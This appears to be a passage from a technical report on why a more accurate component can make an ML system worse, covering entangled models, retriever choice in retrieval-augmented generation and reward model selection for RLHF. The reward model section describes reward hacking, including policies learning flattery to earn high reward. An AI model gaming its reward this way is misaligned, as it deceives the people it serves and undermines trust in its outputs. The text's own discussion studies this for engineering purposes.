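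Errors seldom fit together this neatly outside constructed examples. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes a more realistic version, based on experience at Google. Engineers often combine several models that make different mistakes, so that when one is wrong the others can outvote it. Improving one model can make the combination less accurate if its remaining mistakes coincide more often with those of the others. Wu and colleagues suggest that this could happen in advertising, where one model predicts clicks and another predicts purchases. Nobody can buy through an advertisement without clicking on it first, so the two models' predictions may be closely related.

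When the part and the system have the same task and the combiner is retrained, such a reversal is possible only if the new part still makes mistakes. If *u* were right in all ten cases, the combiner could copy its output and be right in all ten.

Economists have a similar result, the theory of the second best. *The General Theory of Second Best* (Lipsey and Lancaster, 1973; first published in 1956) showed that if an economy can't meet one condition for the best outcome, meeting all the others is generally no longer desirable. Similarly, a team that has to keep a flawed *v* may do best with a *u* that isn't the most accurate available. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2019) explains that the theorem applies to optimisation in general, though it assumes gradually adjustable quantities, so it is only an analogy for swapping whole parts. The theorem also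 doesn't justify keeping old parts by default. *Generality Versus Context Specificity* (Lipsey) argues that without specific knowledge of the situation, there is no general presumption for or against making a change.

### A downstream part that nobody retrained

The reversals described so far can occur even after retraining. A simpler kind occurs when a downstream part has adapted to the old part's faults and nobody updates it. Suppose the team in the ten-case example installs the new *u* but leaves the combiner unchanged, so it still answers "positive" whenever the labels agree. It is now right in five cases instead of ten. Retraining the combiner would raise that to eight, but it would still get the other two wrong because of the compatibility error.

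Sculley and colleagues summarize entanglement as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input to a model change, the best way to use its other inputs may change as well. They apply this to models that engineers retrain and models that adapt continuously, but one of their examples concerns a downstream model that has become outdated. The model has learned to compensate for a consistent error in one of its inputs. When the owner of the input corrects the error without telling anyone, the model keeps compensating for it. Suppose a thermometer used to read five degrees too high, and a system learned to switch on the cooling at a reading of 30, when the true temperature was 25. Once the thermometer is corrected, the cooling doesn't start until the true temperature reaches 30. Moving the threshold to 25 would fix the problem.

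Such adaptations can accumulate. Sculley and colleagues describe engineers who adapt a model to a slightly different problem by training a small second model to correct its output. Others may then build further corrections on top. Eventually, making any one of the models more accurate can harm the system, which they call an "improvement deadlock". Sometimes the upstream team doesn't know who uses its model's output, so it can't warn them to retrain. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, describe the same risk in systems whose later parts suppress the faults of earlier ones, with an example from image captioning. In reinforcement learning, a policy can adapt to a reward model's faults by learning to exploit them.

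A team can also write a prompt that works around a part's faults. Suppose a program that reads scanned letters often gets the dates wrong, so the team instructs the language model downstream to ignore them. Replacing the program with one that reads dates correctly won't improve the system's results until someone removes that instruction, and the team could easily conclude, wrongly, that accurate dates don't matter.

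Sculley and colleagues draw on engineering experience rather than measurements, so their phrase doesn't establish how often changing a part causes problems. Taken literally, it is also an exaggeration, because Frustum PointNet's three-dimensional score for pedestrians barely changed when Wu and colleagues replaced the depth estimator.

Researchers often propose clearer boundaries between parts to reduce entanglement. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (2026) attributes entanglement to training a system as a single unit, and considers whether perception, reasoning and decision-making could be separate layers that evolve independently. Separation would make it easier to locate the effects of a change, but it wouldn't prevent reversals. Wu and colleagues' depth estimator and detectors were already separate models with a fixed data format between them, and most of the detectors still got worse. A data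 format determines what kind of information passes between parts, but the errors in that information can change from one version to the next.

Wu and colleagues suggest constraining the outputs more tightly. One way is to calibrate a classifier, so that when it gives a probability of 70%, it is right about 70% of the time. This should help a downstream part that relies on those probabilities, since a given probability would mean much the same in the old and new versions. It would not help the combiner in the ten-case example, which receives only yes-or-no labels.

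A team that can retrain its downstream parts can measure how much of a drop comes from their adaptation to the old part by testing the system three times: as it was, with only the new part installed, and with the new part installed and everything downstream retrained. In the ten-case example, the system would get ten, five and eight cases right. With only the first two results, the team might blame the new *u* for all five lost cases, although the outdated combiner caused three of them.

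## Choosing a retriever

A team can usually replace a retriever without changing the language model that reads its passages. Leaderboards rank retrievers by how well they find relevant passages, but users see only the answers the language model writes. Whether a higher retrieval score leads to better answers depends on how the model handles everything in its prompt, including unhelpful passages.

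### Recall, precision and nDCG

*Recall at k* is the share of relevant passages that appear in the first *k* results. If each question has one relevant passage, average recall is the share of questions for which the retriever found it. *Precision at k* is the share of the first *k* results that are relevant. Returning more passages cannot lower recall, but it usually lowers precision.

*nDCG* (normalized discounted cumulative gain) also depends on the order of the results. Each passage contributes its relevance grade divided by log₂(*i* + 1), where *i* is its rank. The score is the total for the first *k* passages divided by the total for the best possible order. If only one passage is relevant, nDCG is 1 when that passage comes first, 0.63 when it comes second and 0.5 when it comes third.

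All three scores depend on what counts as finding a passage. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, Brabant (2026) tested a company's system on 96 questions about its telecommunications business. People's ratings of the answers correlated at 0.35 with recall when Brabant counted how many words of the needed text the retriever returned, and at 0.05 when any passage from the right document counted as a success. Both figures compare questions within one system, so they may partly reflect how hard the questions were, and they don't predict what a different retriever would do.

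Each retriever score can rise while the system's answers get worse. Recall, for example, rises if the retriever returns more passages, even if the extra passages cause the generator to give more wrong answers than they prevent.

A retriever with higher precision can make an answer worse. Suppose a nurse asks how to give a drug, and a good answer needs both the dose and the reasons to withhold it. The old retriever returns one passage on each and one irrelevant passage, so its precision is two-thirds. The new one returns three passages about the dose, so its precision is 1, but the answer no longer includes the reasons to withhold the drug.

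Suppose the new retriever moves the only relevant passage from third place to first, which doubles nDCG from 0.5 to 1. It also fills the other two places with passages that seem to answer the question but are about a different drug. nDCG gives every irrelevant passage zero, whether harmless or misleading, so the score is still 1 even if the generator copies the wrong dose. This is a case of loss mismatch because the retrieval test and the system test penalize different errors.

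### From recall to accuracy

A simple identity shows how recall can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose each question needs one passage, and let *R* be the share of questions for which the retriever finds it. Let *a1* be the system's accuracy on those questions and *a0* its accuracy on the rest. Then

accuracy = *R* × *a1* + (1 − *R*) × *a0*

The following numbers are invented. With 5 passages per question, *R* is 0.70, *a1* is 0.80 and *a0* is 0.20, so accuracy is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. The team then raises the number of passages to 20. *R* rises to 0.80, but the generator must pick out the right passage from many more wrong ones, and *a1* falls to 0.65. When the needed passage is missing, the additional wrong passages can mislead the generator, and *a0* falls to 0.15. Accuracy falls to 0.52 + 0.03 = 0.55.

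If *a1* and *a0* had stayed the same, the extra recall would have raised accuracy to 0.68. The generator's poorer use of its passages therefore lowered accuracy by 13 points, more than twice what the extra recall would have added. With *a0* at 0.15, accuracy would not have changed if *a1* had fallen only to about 0.74.

The identity also explains many cases in which better recall doesn't improve the whole system. If *a1* and *a0* stay the same, a rise in recall increases the system's score by that rise multiplied by (*a1* − *a0*). This difference is small when the generator already knows most of the answers or makes little use of the passages, so even a large rise in recall hardly changes the score.

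### Distracting passages

A *distracting passage* looks relevant but doesn't contain the answer, and it misleads the model that reads it. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of adding one. They used 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia passage known to contain the answer. Llama 2, a small model from 2023, answered 56.4% correctly when it received only the passage with the answer. When a distracting passage came before that one, accuracy fell to 42.8%. It was 40.7% when the distracting passage came from a different retriever, which had been trained to tell relevant passages from similar ones.

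Cuconasu and colleagues also ran ordinary searches, which might not return the right passage. When they went from two passages to four with BM25, a long-established method that matches words, the share of questions with the answer somewhere in the results rose from 41% to 52%, but the share answered correctly fell from 22.1% to 20.3%. This reversal was small and temporary. Accuracy rose to 22.4% with five passages and 24.9% with eight.

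The pattern was clearer when more passages were retrieved. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested four long-context language models with varying numbers of passages from BM25 and from e5, a stronger retriever that compares embeddings. With 40 passages, recall was 0.73 for BM25 and 0.90 for e5. As the number of passages grew, answers based on e5's results improved at first, then declined sharply or levelled off. Answers based on BM25's results mostly kept improving or declined slightly.

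Recall rose with every increase in the number of passages, so wherever the answers got worse, this was a reversal if recall was the component score. Precision fell, so a team that monitored it would have had some warning. The steeper decline with e5 does not by itself show a reversal between retrievers, because answer quality with e5 could fall further from a higher peak and still be better than with BM25.

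To find out why the decline was steeper, Jin and colleagues gave the models one right passage and a growing number of wrong ones from different retrievers. Wrong passages from stronger retrievers harmed the models' answers more than those from weaker ones, probably because the wrong passages that a stronger retriever ranks highly look more like answers. But the experiment supplied the right passage every time, so it left out the main advantage of a stronger retriever, which is finding that passage more often. It shows how a better retriever can lower *a1*, but not that the loss outweighs the gain in *R*.

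### Measuring distraction

In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measure how much an irrelevant passage distracts a language model. They give the model a question and the passage, and tell it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model replies with anything else, so a score near 1 means that the model almost always tries to answer.

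They then added passages with high or low scores to prompts that already contained the right passage. For the largest of seven models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, accuracy was 81.1% with the right passage alone, 80.1% with a weakly distracting passage added and 75.2% with a strongly distracting one. Across the seven models, one strongly distracting passage lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points.

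There is also reason to be careful with *rerankers*, slower models that read the question together with each of the retriever's top results and reorder them. By the same measure, adding a reranker consistently made the irrelevant passages near the top more distracting. Neither nDCG nor precision would show this, but a team could report the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages beside either score.

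A team should measure distraction with the generator it uses. Amiraz and colleagues suggest that distraction depends little on the model, because different models rank passages in a similar order, but models with similar rankings can still differ greatly in how much a passage harms them. In one of the paper's examples, a passage naming the wrong film for a Willie Nelson song had a distracting effect of 1.00 for two small models but only 0.04 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

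The same study measured *a1* and *a0* on a test set that mixed ordinary search results with deliberately difficult passages. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, answered 56.7% of questions correctly when a relevant passage was present and 12.8% when none was, for an overall accuracy of 40.3%. After training on 800 questions with highly distracting passages, it scored 59.8% and 32.0%, for an overall accuracy of 49.4%.

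Accuracy therefore rose by nine points without any change to the retrieved passages. The training also made better retrieval less valuable, because the difference between *a1* and *a0* shrank from 44 points to 28. Assuming better retrieval leaves *a1* and *a0* unchanged, finding the relevant passage for ten more questions per hundred would have added about 4.4 correct answers before the training but only 2.8 after it. Improving the generator first can therefore leave little reason to install a new retriever.

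### Content or length

Adding a distracting passage also makes the prompt longer, which might do harm whatever the passage contains. If length is the problem, the team should send fewer passages, but if misleading content is the problem, it should choose them better.

When Cuconasu and colleagues replaced the distracting passage with one picked at random from Wikipedia, Llama 2's accuracy was 48.6%. More than half of the drop from 56.4% to 42.8% therefore occurred even with a passage unrelated to the question.

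In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) kept the context length almost constant. They gave two small models 20 short passages per question, one of which contained the answer. In one version, the other 19 were the wrong passages that BM25 ranked highest. In the other, they replaced 15 of those 19 with passages that BM25 ranked much lower.

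| Passages in the prompt | Phi-2, exact answers | Qwen2.5-1.5B, exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right passage only | 52.5% | 51.5% |
| Right passage and 19 top-ranked wrong ones | 24.5% | 22.0% |
| Right passage, 4 top-ranked and 15 low-ranked wrong ones | 30.5% | 26.5% |

Replacing the most similar passages helped, although the gain for Qwen was within the margin of error. Misleading content therefore does harm beyond the length it adds to the prompt, but most of the loss remained after the replacement. The four top-ranked passages still in the prompt may have caused some of the remaining loss, so the experiment doesn't exactly separate the effect of content from that of length. The result also depended on passage length. With passages of 80 words instead of 50, Qwen gave no more exact answers after the replacement.

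Newer models appear less sensitive to extra documents. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) asked models 270 questions about long documents, adding either documents on the same topic or unrelated ones of similar length. GPT-5 mini answered 76.3% correctly with the right document alone, 74.8% with four unrelated documents added, and 70.7% with four on the same topic added. The difference between the two kinds was statistically significant when results for two and four added documents were pooled. For Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, the differences were smaller and went in both directions.

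Tests with whole documents differ from tests with short passages, so the smaller effect may not be due only to better models. Still, a gain in recall can more easily outweigh a loss of a few points. In the invented example, *a1* could have fallen by about six points without making the whole system worse. The large losses measured with Llama 2 are therefore not a reliable estimate of what a current system would lose, and a team with a newer generator has more reason to expect a better retriever to help.

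### The retriever in Zanzibar

MAM-AI, the clinical assistant for nurses and midwives, also had a newer generator, but a better retriever still didn't improve its answers. Ren replaced the embedding model Gecko with EmbeddingGemma and, in a separate experiment, added a reranker to Gecko. The table gives precision for the three passages in the prompt, on the retrieval benchmark and on the Kenyan cases. The last two columns give the share of key facts in the answers, with the original prompt and with a redesigned one that discouraged the model from just telling the nurse to consult a doctor.

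| Retrieval | Precision, benchmark | Precision, Kenyan cases | Key facts, original prompt | Key facts, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.178 | 0.328 |
| Gecko | 0.477 | 0.270 | 0.125 | 0.268 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.784 | 0.396 | 0.126 | 0.279 |
| Gecko with reranker | 0.72–0.79 | 0.24–0.28 | 0.12 | – |

The two changes failed at different points. The reranker, trained on nearly 159,000 graded pairs of questions and passages, did very well on the benchmark. But on the Kenyan cases it found no more relevant passages than Gecko alone, so the generator received no better input. Here the benchmark failed to represent the questions that nurses ask. EmbeddingGemma did find more relevant passages on the Kenyan cases, though its gain was less than half as large as on the benchmark. The generator received these passages, but they made no difference to its answers.

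The system scored highest with no retrieval, by about 0.05 under either prompt, while two runs of the same configuration differed by only 0.013. The new prompt reduced the share of answers telling nurses to see a doctor from 33% to 3%, but EmbeddingGemma still scored only 0.011 higher than Gecko, which is within the variation between runs. Those answers were therefore not hiding a benefit from better retrieval.

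Ren concludes that the generator, not the retriever, limits the answers. Results from larger models partly support this. On a separate set of health questions, retrieval lowered the score by 0.01 for the 4-billion-parameter model in the app, but by 0.10 for a 33-billion-parameter model. A larger model already knows more medicine, so it benefits less from a retrieved passage, and a bad passage does more damage to its answers.

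But the figures are also consistent with neither retriever being good enough on these cases. Even with EmbeddingGemma, about 60% of the passages in the prompt were irrelevant, and the average passage had a relevance grade of 2.13 out of 6, below the 3 that counted as useful. Yet when Ren pooled the top 20 results of seven retrievers, 89% of the Kenyan questions had at least one passage with a complete and specific answer. Giving the generator those passages and counting the key facts in its answers would help distinguish the two explanations. If the answers improved, a much better retriever would be worth having, even though this moderately better one was not.

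Retrieval can matter a great deal for individual questions. Ren asked about the same pregnant patient twice, first describing her condition as "severe nausea" and then using its clinical name, hyperemesis gravidarum. The first search found a passage on treatment, and the answer named several drugs. The second found a definition and a student exercise, and the answer mentioned only "an antiemetic". Because retrieval helps with some questions and harms others, an average over 312 cases hides these differences.

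That suggests using retrieval only on questions where it helps. In a test on 300 questions with another generator, choosing perfectly when to retrieve would have raised the share of key facts from 0.297 to 0.354. But the retriever's similarity scores were no better than chance at identifying the questions where retrieval helped.

Safety didn't improve either. With the new prompt, an automated judge rated about 16% of answers as harmful or potentially harmful, with either retriever or with none. Retrieval does let the app cite the page of a guideline so that a nurse can check the advice. Neither the key facts nor the harm rate measures that benefit.

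### When retrieval scores predict answers

The strongest evidence for retrieval scores comes from systems that write reports. Samuel, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, tested 15 combinations of retrievers and rerankers. Human assessors listed the separate facts, or *nuggets*, that each report should contain. The system score was the share of nuggets that appeared in the report with a proper citation. One retrieval score was α-nDCG, a version of nDCG that gives less credit for a nugget that a higher-ranked passage already contains. It would have penalized the retriever that returned three passages about the same dose.

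On 19 requests for reports on Chinese, Persian and Russian news, with a system that searched only once, α-nDCG had a correlation of 0.81 with the share of nuggets in the reports. Ordinary nDCG from a separate English benchmark had a higher correlation, 0.90. Public retrieval scores can therefore be a good guide to which retrievers to try, even for a different collection in other languages.

Retrieval scores are a weaker guide to choosing among the best. The four combinations with the lowest α-nDCG account for most of the 0.81 correlation. Among the other eleven, the correlation in the published scores is about −0.1, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few points. The English benchmark's correlation is still about 0.7 for the same eleven, but mainly because one retriever did worst on both measures.

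The link also weakens when the language model does more of the searching. The correlation with α-nDCG fell to 0.49 for a system that wrote two additional queries, and to 0.29 for one that repeatedly looked for gaps in its information and searched again. A model that can rephrase its query may eventually find, even with a poor retriever, what a good retriever would have returned on the first search. Samuel and colleagues warn that systems that search this way don't necessarily write better reports.

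Their tables also show one apparent reversal, on a different set of questions in English. Adding a reranker to BM25 raised α-nDCG from 0.45 to 0.63, but the share of nuggets in one system's answers fell from 0.51 to 0.26. This is probably a failed run, because the other 14 combinations all scored between 0.51 and 0.62 in that system, and the same reranker changed the result by less than 0.03 with each of the other four retrievers.

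Samuel and colleagues found a more believable reversal with video. Their system wrote articles about news events from retrieved videos, and they tested it using five retrievers, each with and without a reranker. The reranker raised the retrieval scores of all five. With four of them, the share of expected facts that the articles covered fell by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points, while the share of the articles' claims that were correct rose by 3 to 10 points. The researchers suggest that the language model already had information about these events, so the videos served mainly to check it. Whether the reranker improved the system depends on whether readers care more about completeness or correctness.

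### When large differences in retrieval hardly matter

A retriever that compares embeddings usually saves time by searching for approximately the closest passages instead of checking every one. Engineers evaluate this shortcut with a different kind of recall, the share of the truly closest passages that it returns. In *ANN Search*, Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026) tested how much this recall affects the answers. They used ten passages per question and replaced up to six of the closest with the next closest, lowering recall from 1.0 to 0.4. On three sets of questions with human-written answers, the average grade from a language model changed by less than 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

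Finding the needed passage still matters despite this result. The eleventh-closest passage is often about as useful as the tenth, so this kind of recall can fall a lot while *R* hardly changes. The measures of answer quality were also rather insensitive to errors. Average grades were already around 9 out of 10, and the other measures compared the wording or general meaning of the answers, so a wrong name or date might have lowered the scores very little. The result also doesn't cover an index that has lost passages through a fault, because the replacements here were always the next best ones.

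HNSW, a widely used search method, needed on average nine times as many distance calculations to reach 95% recall as to reach 95% on a measure of how close the returned items were to the query. A team considering a more exhaustive search may therefore find that much of the extra computation does nothing for users.

Search agents also make the choice of embedding model matter less. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026) let a language model plan searches, read the results and search again before choosing the ten best documents. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of searches that require reasoning, a strong embedding model beat a weak one by 18.7 points of nDCG with a single search, but by only 7.4 points when the agent did the searching. Averaged over two benchmarks, the agent reduced the gap by 57%.

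The stronger embedding model still came out ahead every time, so a better component still improved the system's results, but by less. Those results measure how well the system ranks documents, which is itself a component score if another model then writes an answer. The agent is also expensive to run, taking 107 seconds per query instead of 0.67 and reading about 764,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A team whose product already includes such an agent has less to gain from a better embedding model, but adding an agent just to avoid replacing the embedding model would rarely make sense.

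### What to measure before changing a retriever

The most useful measurement uses the team's existing retriever. The team collects questions from its own users, writes down the correct answers and marks the passages that contain them. It then runs the existing system, without changing the generator, prompt or number of passages, and calculates *R*, *a1* and *a0*. If *a1* and *a0* stayed the same, a perfect retriever would add only (1 − *R*) × (*a1* − *a0*) to accuracy. In the invented example with five passages, that is 0.30 × 0.60, or 18 percentage points. If the result is two points, the team should work on something else.

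It is also useful to run the same questions without retrieval, as Ren did. This differs from *a0*, which measures accuracy when the prompt contains only unhelpful passages. If the system does better without retrieval, the team should check whether the generator can use good passages before looking for a retriever that finds more of them.

A candidate retriever then needs a swap test on the same questions. Comparing the new *a1* and *a0* with the old ones can be misleading, because the two retrievers find the needed passage for different questions. These results for 100 questions are invented:

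| Which retriever found the needed passage | Questions | Right with old retriever | Right with new retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 70 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the new one | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Neither | 20 | 3 | 3 |

The new retriever's *a1* is 60 out of 80, or 0.75, down from 0.80 for the old one, and its *a0* has fallen from 0.20 to 0.15. The system still answers one more question correctly, and results have not got worse on any group of questions, although both figures suggest that the generator is having more trouble with its passages. The figures fell because the ten questions that moved from one category to the other were harder than those the old retriever could already handle and easier than those neither retriever could.

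Comparing the groups avoids this mistake and indicates what to fix. If accuracy falls on questions where both retrievers found the needed passage, the new retriever's other passages are probably getting in the way. The team can then send fewer passages, or put the highest-ranked ones at the beginning and end of the prompt. Jin and colleagues found that this reordering helped when there were many passages but not when there were few. If the new retriever alone succeeded on hardly any questions, its benchmark score doesn't carry over to the questions this team's users ask. If it alone succeeded on many questions but the answers to them are no better, the generator either knew the answers already or can't use the passages. Running those questions without retrieval will show which.

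## Choosing a reward model

A team can test a new retriever by rerunning the same questions through the system. A reward model used to train a policy is harder to test, because a direct comparison means training one policy with the old reward model and another with the new one. Comparing benchmark scores takes much less compute. Those scores are a good guide when the reward model is used only to pick the best of several finished answers, as in best-of-N sampling, but a much weaker one when it is used to train a policy.

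### Accuracy and the training objective

The usual component score for a reward model is *pairwise accuracy*. Each test case has a prompt and two answers, one labeled as better. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the reward model gives that answer the higher reward, so guessing scores 50%.

Training has a different aim. The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase this quantity:

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting policy

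The average covers the policy's own answers to the training prompts. *KL divergence* measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started, and λ sets how heavily that change is penalized. The penalty helps the policy keep abilities it already had.

The reward in this formula comes from the reward model, which only approximates the *true reward*, or what people want. In *reward hacking*, a policy learns to write answers that earn high rewards without being good. Flattery can earn high rewards in this way, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was excessively flattering. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *over-optimisation* as the stage at which raising the reward model's score further lowers the true reward.

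### Early experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation without paying for human judgements. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and its scores counted as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which Gao and colleagues used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they optimised a policy against one of the smaller models, the true reward rose at first and later fell. For best-of-N sampling, it followed the curve

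true reward = *d* × (α − β × *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, and is back to zero when *d* reaches 5. Halving β doubles the peak. Larger reward models and more training data led to higher true rewards, so in this setting better reward models did produce better policies. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training earlier.

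Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that their best language models came from moderately accurate reward models, not from the most accurate ones. They used small T5 language models and a single set of questions. Other reward models judged the results, with accuracies of about 70% for relevance, 78% for factuality and 71% for completeness. These judges were barely more accurate than the best reward models under test, which reached 69%, 77% and 70%, and their errors may have affected the result.

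In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models from one Llama 3 model by flipping different shares of the labels in the training data. They treated each in turn as the true reward and the others as approximations of it. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the final answers was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies. Flipped labels are a simpler kind of error than the consistent biases a real reward model may have, such as favouring long answers, which a policy can learn to exploit.

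### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, but training also depends on how far apart the rewards are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out the consequences. Suppose a policy answers a prompt in one of three ways, each a third of the time, and two reward models score the answers like this:

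| Answer | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Middling | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Poor | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B puts the poor answer above the middling one, so its accuracy is only two-thirds.

In the simplest version of the theory, every possible answer has its own adjustable number, and a higher number makes the answer more likely. Ignoring the KL penalty, training changes that number at a rate of

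probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

For the good answer, this is ⅓ × (0.51 − 0.50), or about 0.003, with model A and ⅓ × (0.90 − 0.40), or about 0.167, with model B. Model B, though less accurate, therefore pushes the policy towards the good answer 50 times as hard.

*Reward variance* measures this spread. It is the average squared difference between an answer's reward and the policy's average reward for the same prompt, weighted by how likely the policy is to give each answer. Here it is about 0.00007 for A and 0.127 for B. Multiplying all of A's rewards by 50 would close the gap, so the comparison makes sense only when both models' rewards have the same overall scale. A model with a wide overall scale can still have low variance for a particular policy. For example, it might give very low rewards to gibberish and nearly equal rewards to all sensible answers,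 so it would be little help to a policy that never writes gibberish.

Razin and colleagues proved that if *V* is the average reward variance at the start of training, the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least

constant × 1 / ∛*V*

Reducing the variance to a thousandth of its value therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. Low variance guarantees slow training, but training with high variance can still be slow or move towards the wrong answers.

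A further theorem shows that a policy can improve quickly with an almost completely inaccurate reward model but take arbitrarily long to improve with a perfectly accurate one. The accurate model ranks every answer correctly but gives nearly equal rewards to all the likely ones. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a much higher reward than the rest and gets almost every other comparison wrong. The theorem proves only that such pairs exist. Razin and colleagues stress that at almost any level of accuracy, policies improve quickly with some reward models and slowly with others.

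By the same reasoning, the best reward model depends on the policy. A reward model that gives a high reward to only one kind of answer has high variance for a policy that sometimes writes such answers and almost none for a policy that never does.

### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. They trained five of these reward models on different mixes of *on-policy* pairs, made of answers from the starting policy, and *off-policy* pairs, taken from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by squeezing the true rewards closer together without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had low variance. They also trained a policy directly on the true reward.

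| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfectly accurate, squeezed | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy, and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

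These correlations come from six reward models, one of them built specifically to be accurate but have low variance. Without that model, the evidence for variance is much weaker. The other five rank in exactly the same order by variance and by on-policy accuracy, so either could explain their results.

The evidence against off-policy accuracy holds even without the artificial model. The published rank correlations are consistent with only one ordering of the six gains. In that ordering, the reward model trained on no on-policy pairs came last, behind even the artificial one, although it had the highest off-policy accuracy of the five ordinary models. The model trained on an even mixture of on-policy and off-policy pairs came first.

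The experiment used a reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, so the results measure how highly ArmoRM scored the policies' outputs, not how much people liked them. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and could turn into losses through reward hacking. So the longer the training run, the more a reward model's accuracy matters relative to how quickly the policy learns from it.

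Razin and colleagues also tried four publicly available reward models on several policies, and which one worked best depended on the policy. High variance can speed up training even when the reward model is inaccurate. One of the four had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own reward the most, but the true reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

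The effect of variance also depends on the training algorithm. These experiments mainly used RLOO, which doesn't adjust for the spread of the rewards. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) points out that without this adjustment, a larger spread in rewards among the answers to a prompt acts like a higher learning rate. Some of the benefit of high variance may therefore come from larger training steps, which a team could also get by raising the learning rate.

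GRPO, another common algorithm, divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. In the three-answer example, the good answer would be 1.22 standard deviations above the average with model A and 1.40 with model B, so the fiftyfold difference would almost disappear. The rewards must still differ, however. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) notes that a group of answers with identical rewards gives no signal. Razin and colleagues report that the practical implications of their theory also hold with GRPO, but a team using GRPO has less reason to reject a reward model for low variance alone.

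### Errors that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at Princeton, examined which ranking errors harm training. Errors about answers that the policy almost never produces make little difference, and some other errors speed training up.

Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. The policy writes the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time, so its average reward is −0.44. The formula above gives a push of 0.01 × 1.44, or 0.014, towards the best answer and 0.30 × 1.24, or 0.372, towards the mediocre one. The policy soon writes the mediocre answer nearly every time, and then improves very slowly because it hardly ever produces the best one.

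Now suppose a faulty reward model gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1. The average reward falls to −0.98, and the push towards the best answer becomes 0.01 × 1.98, or about 0.020. The push towards the mediocre answer is now slightly negative, so the policy moves straight towards the best one. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The faulty model would lose points on an accuracy test that compared the mediocre answer with a bad one.

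They then trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each, repeating every run three times. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward was always below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was no more reliable. A modified accuracy, which ignores an error if the worse answer still earns less than the policy's average reward, usually predicted the gains better, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

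This is stronger evidence than the Pythia experiment against relying on accuracy, because it covers more reward models and policies. But it doesn't test a larger scale, and ArmoRM again supplied the true reward in the main experiments.

### A swap that improved selection and harmed training

Scores on RewardBench 2 tracked the results of best-of-16 sampling much better than those of training, and the scores that Malik and colleagues published contain a clear reversal. The table below covers the 17 reward models they used to train a policy with PPO, starting from Tulu 3 8B, which scored 54.1. The best-of-16 and PPO columns cover different sets of tasks, so figures are comparable only within a column.

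| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, matching prompts, low scores | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

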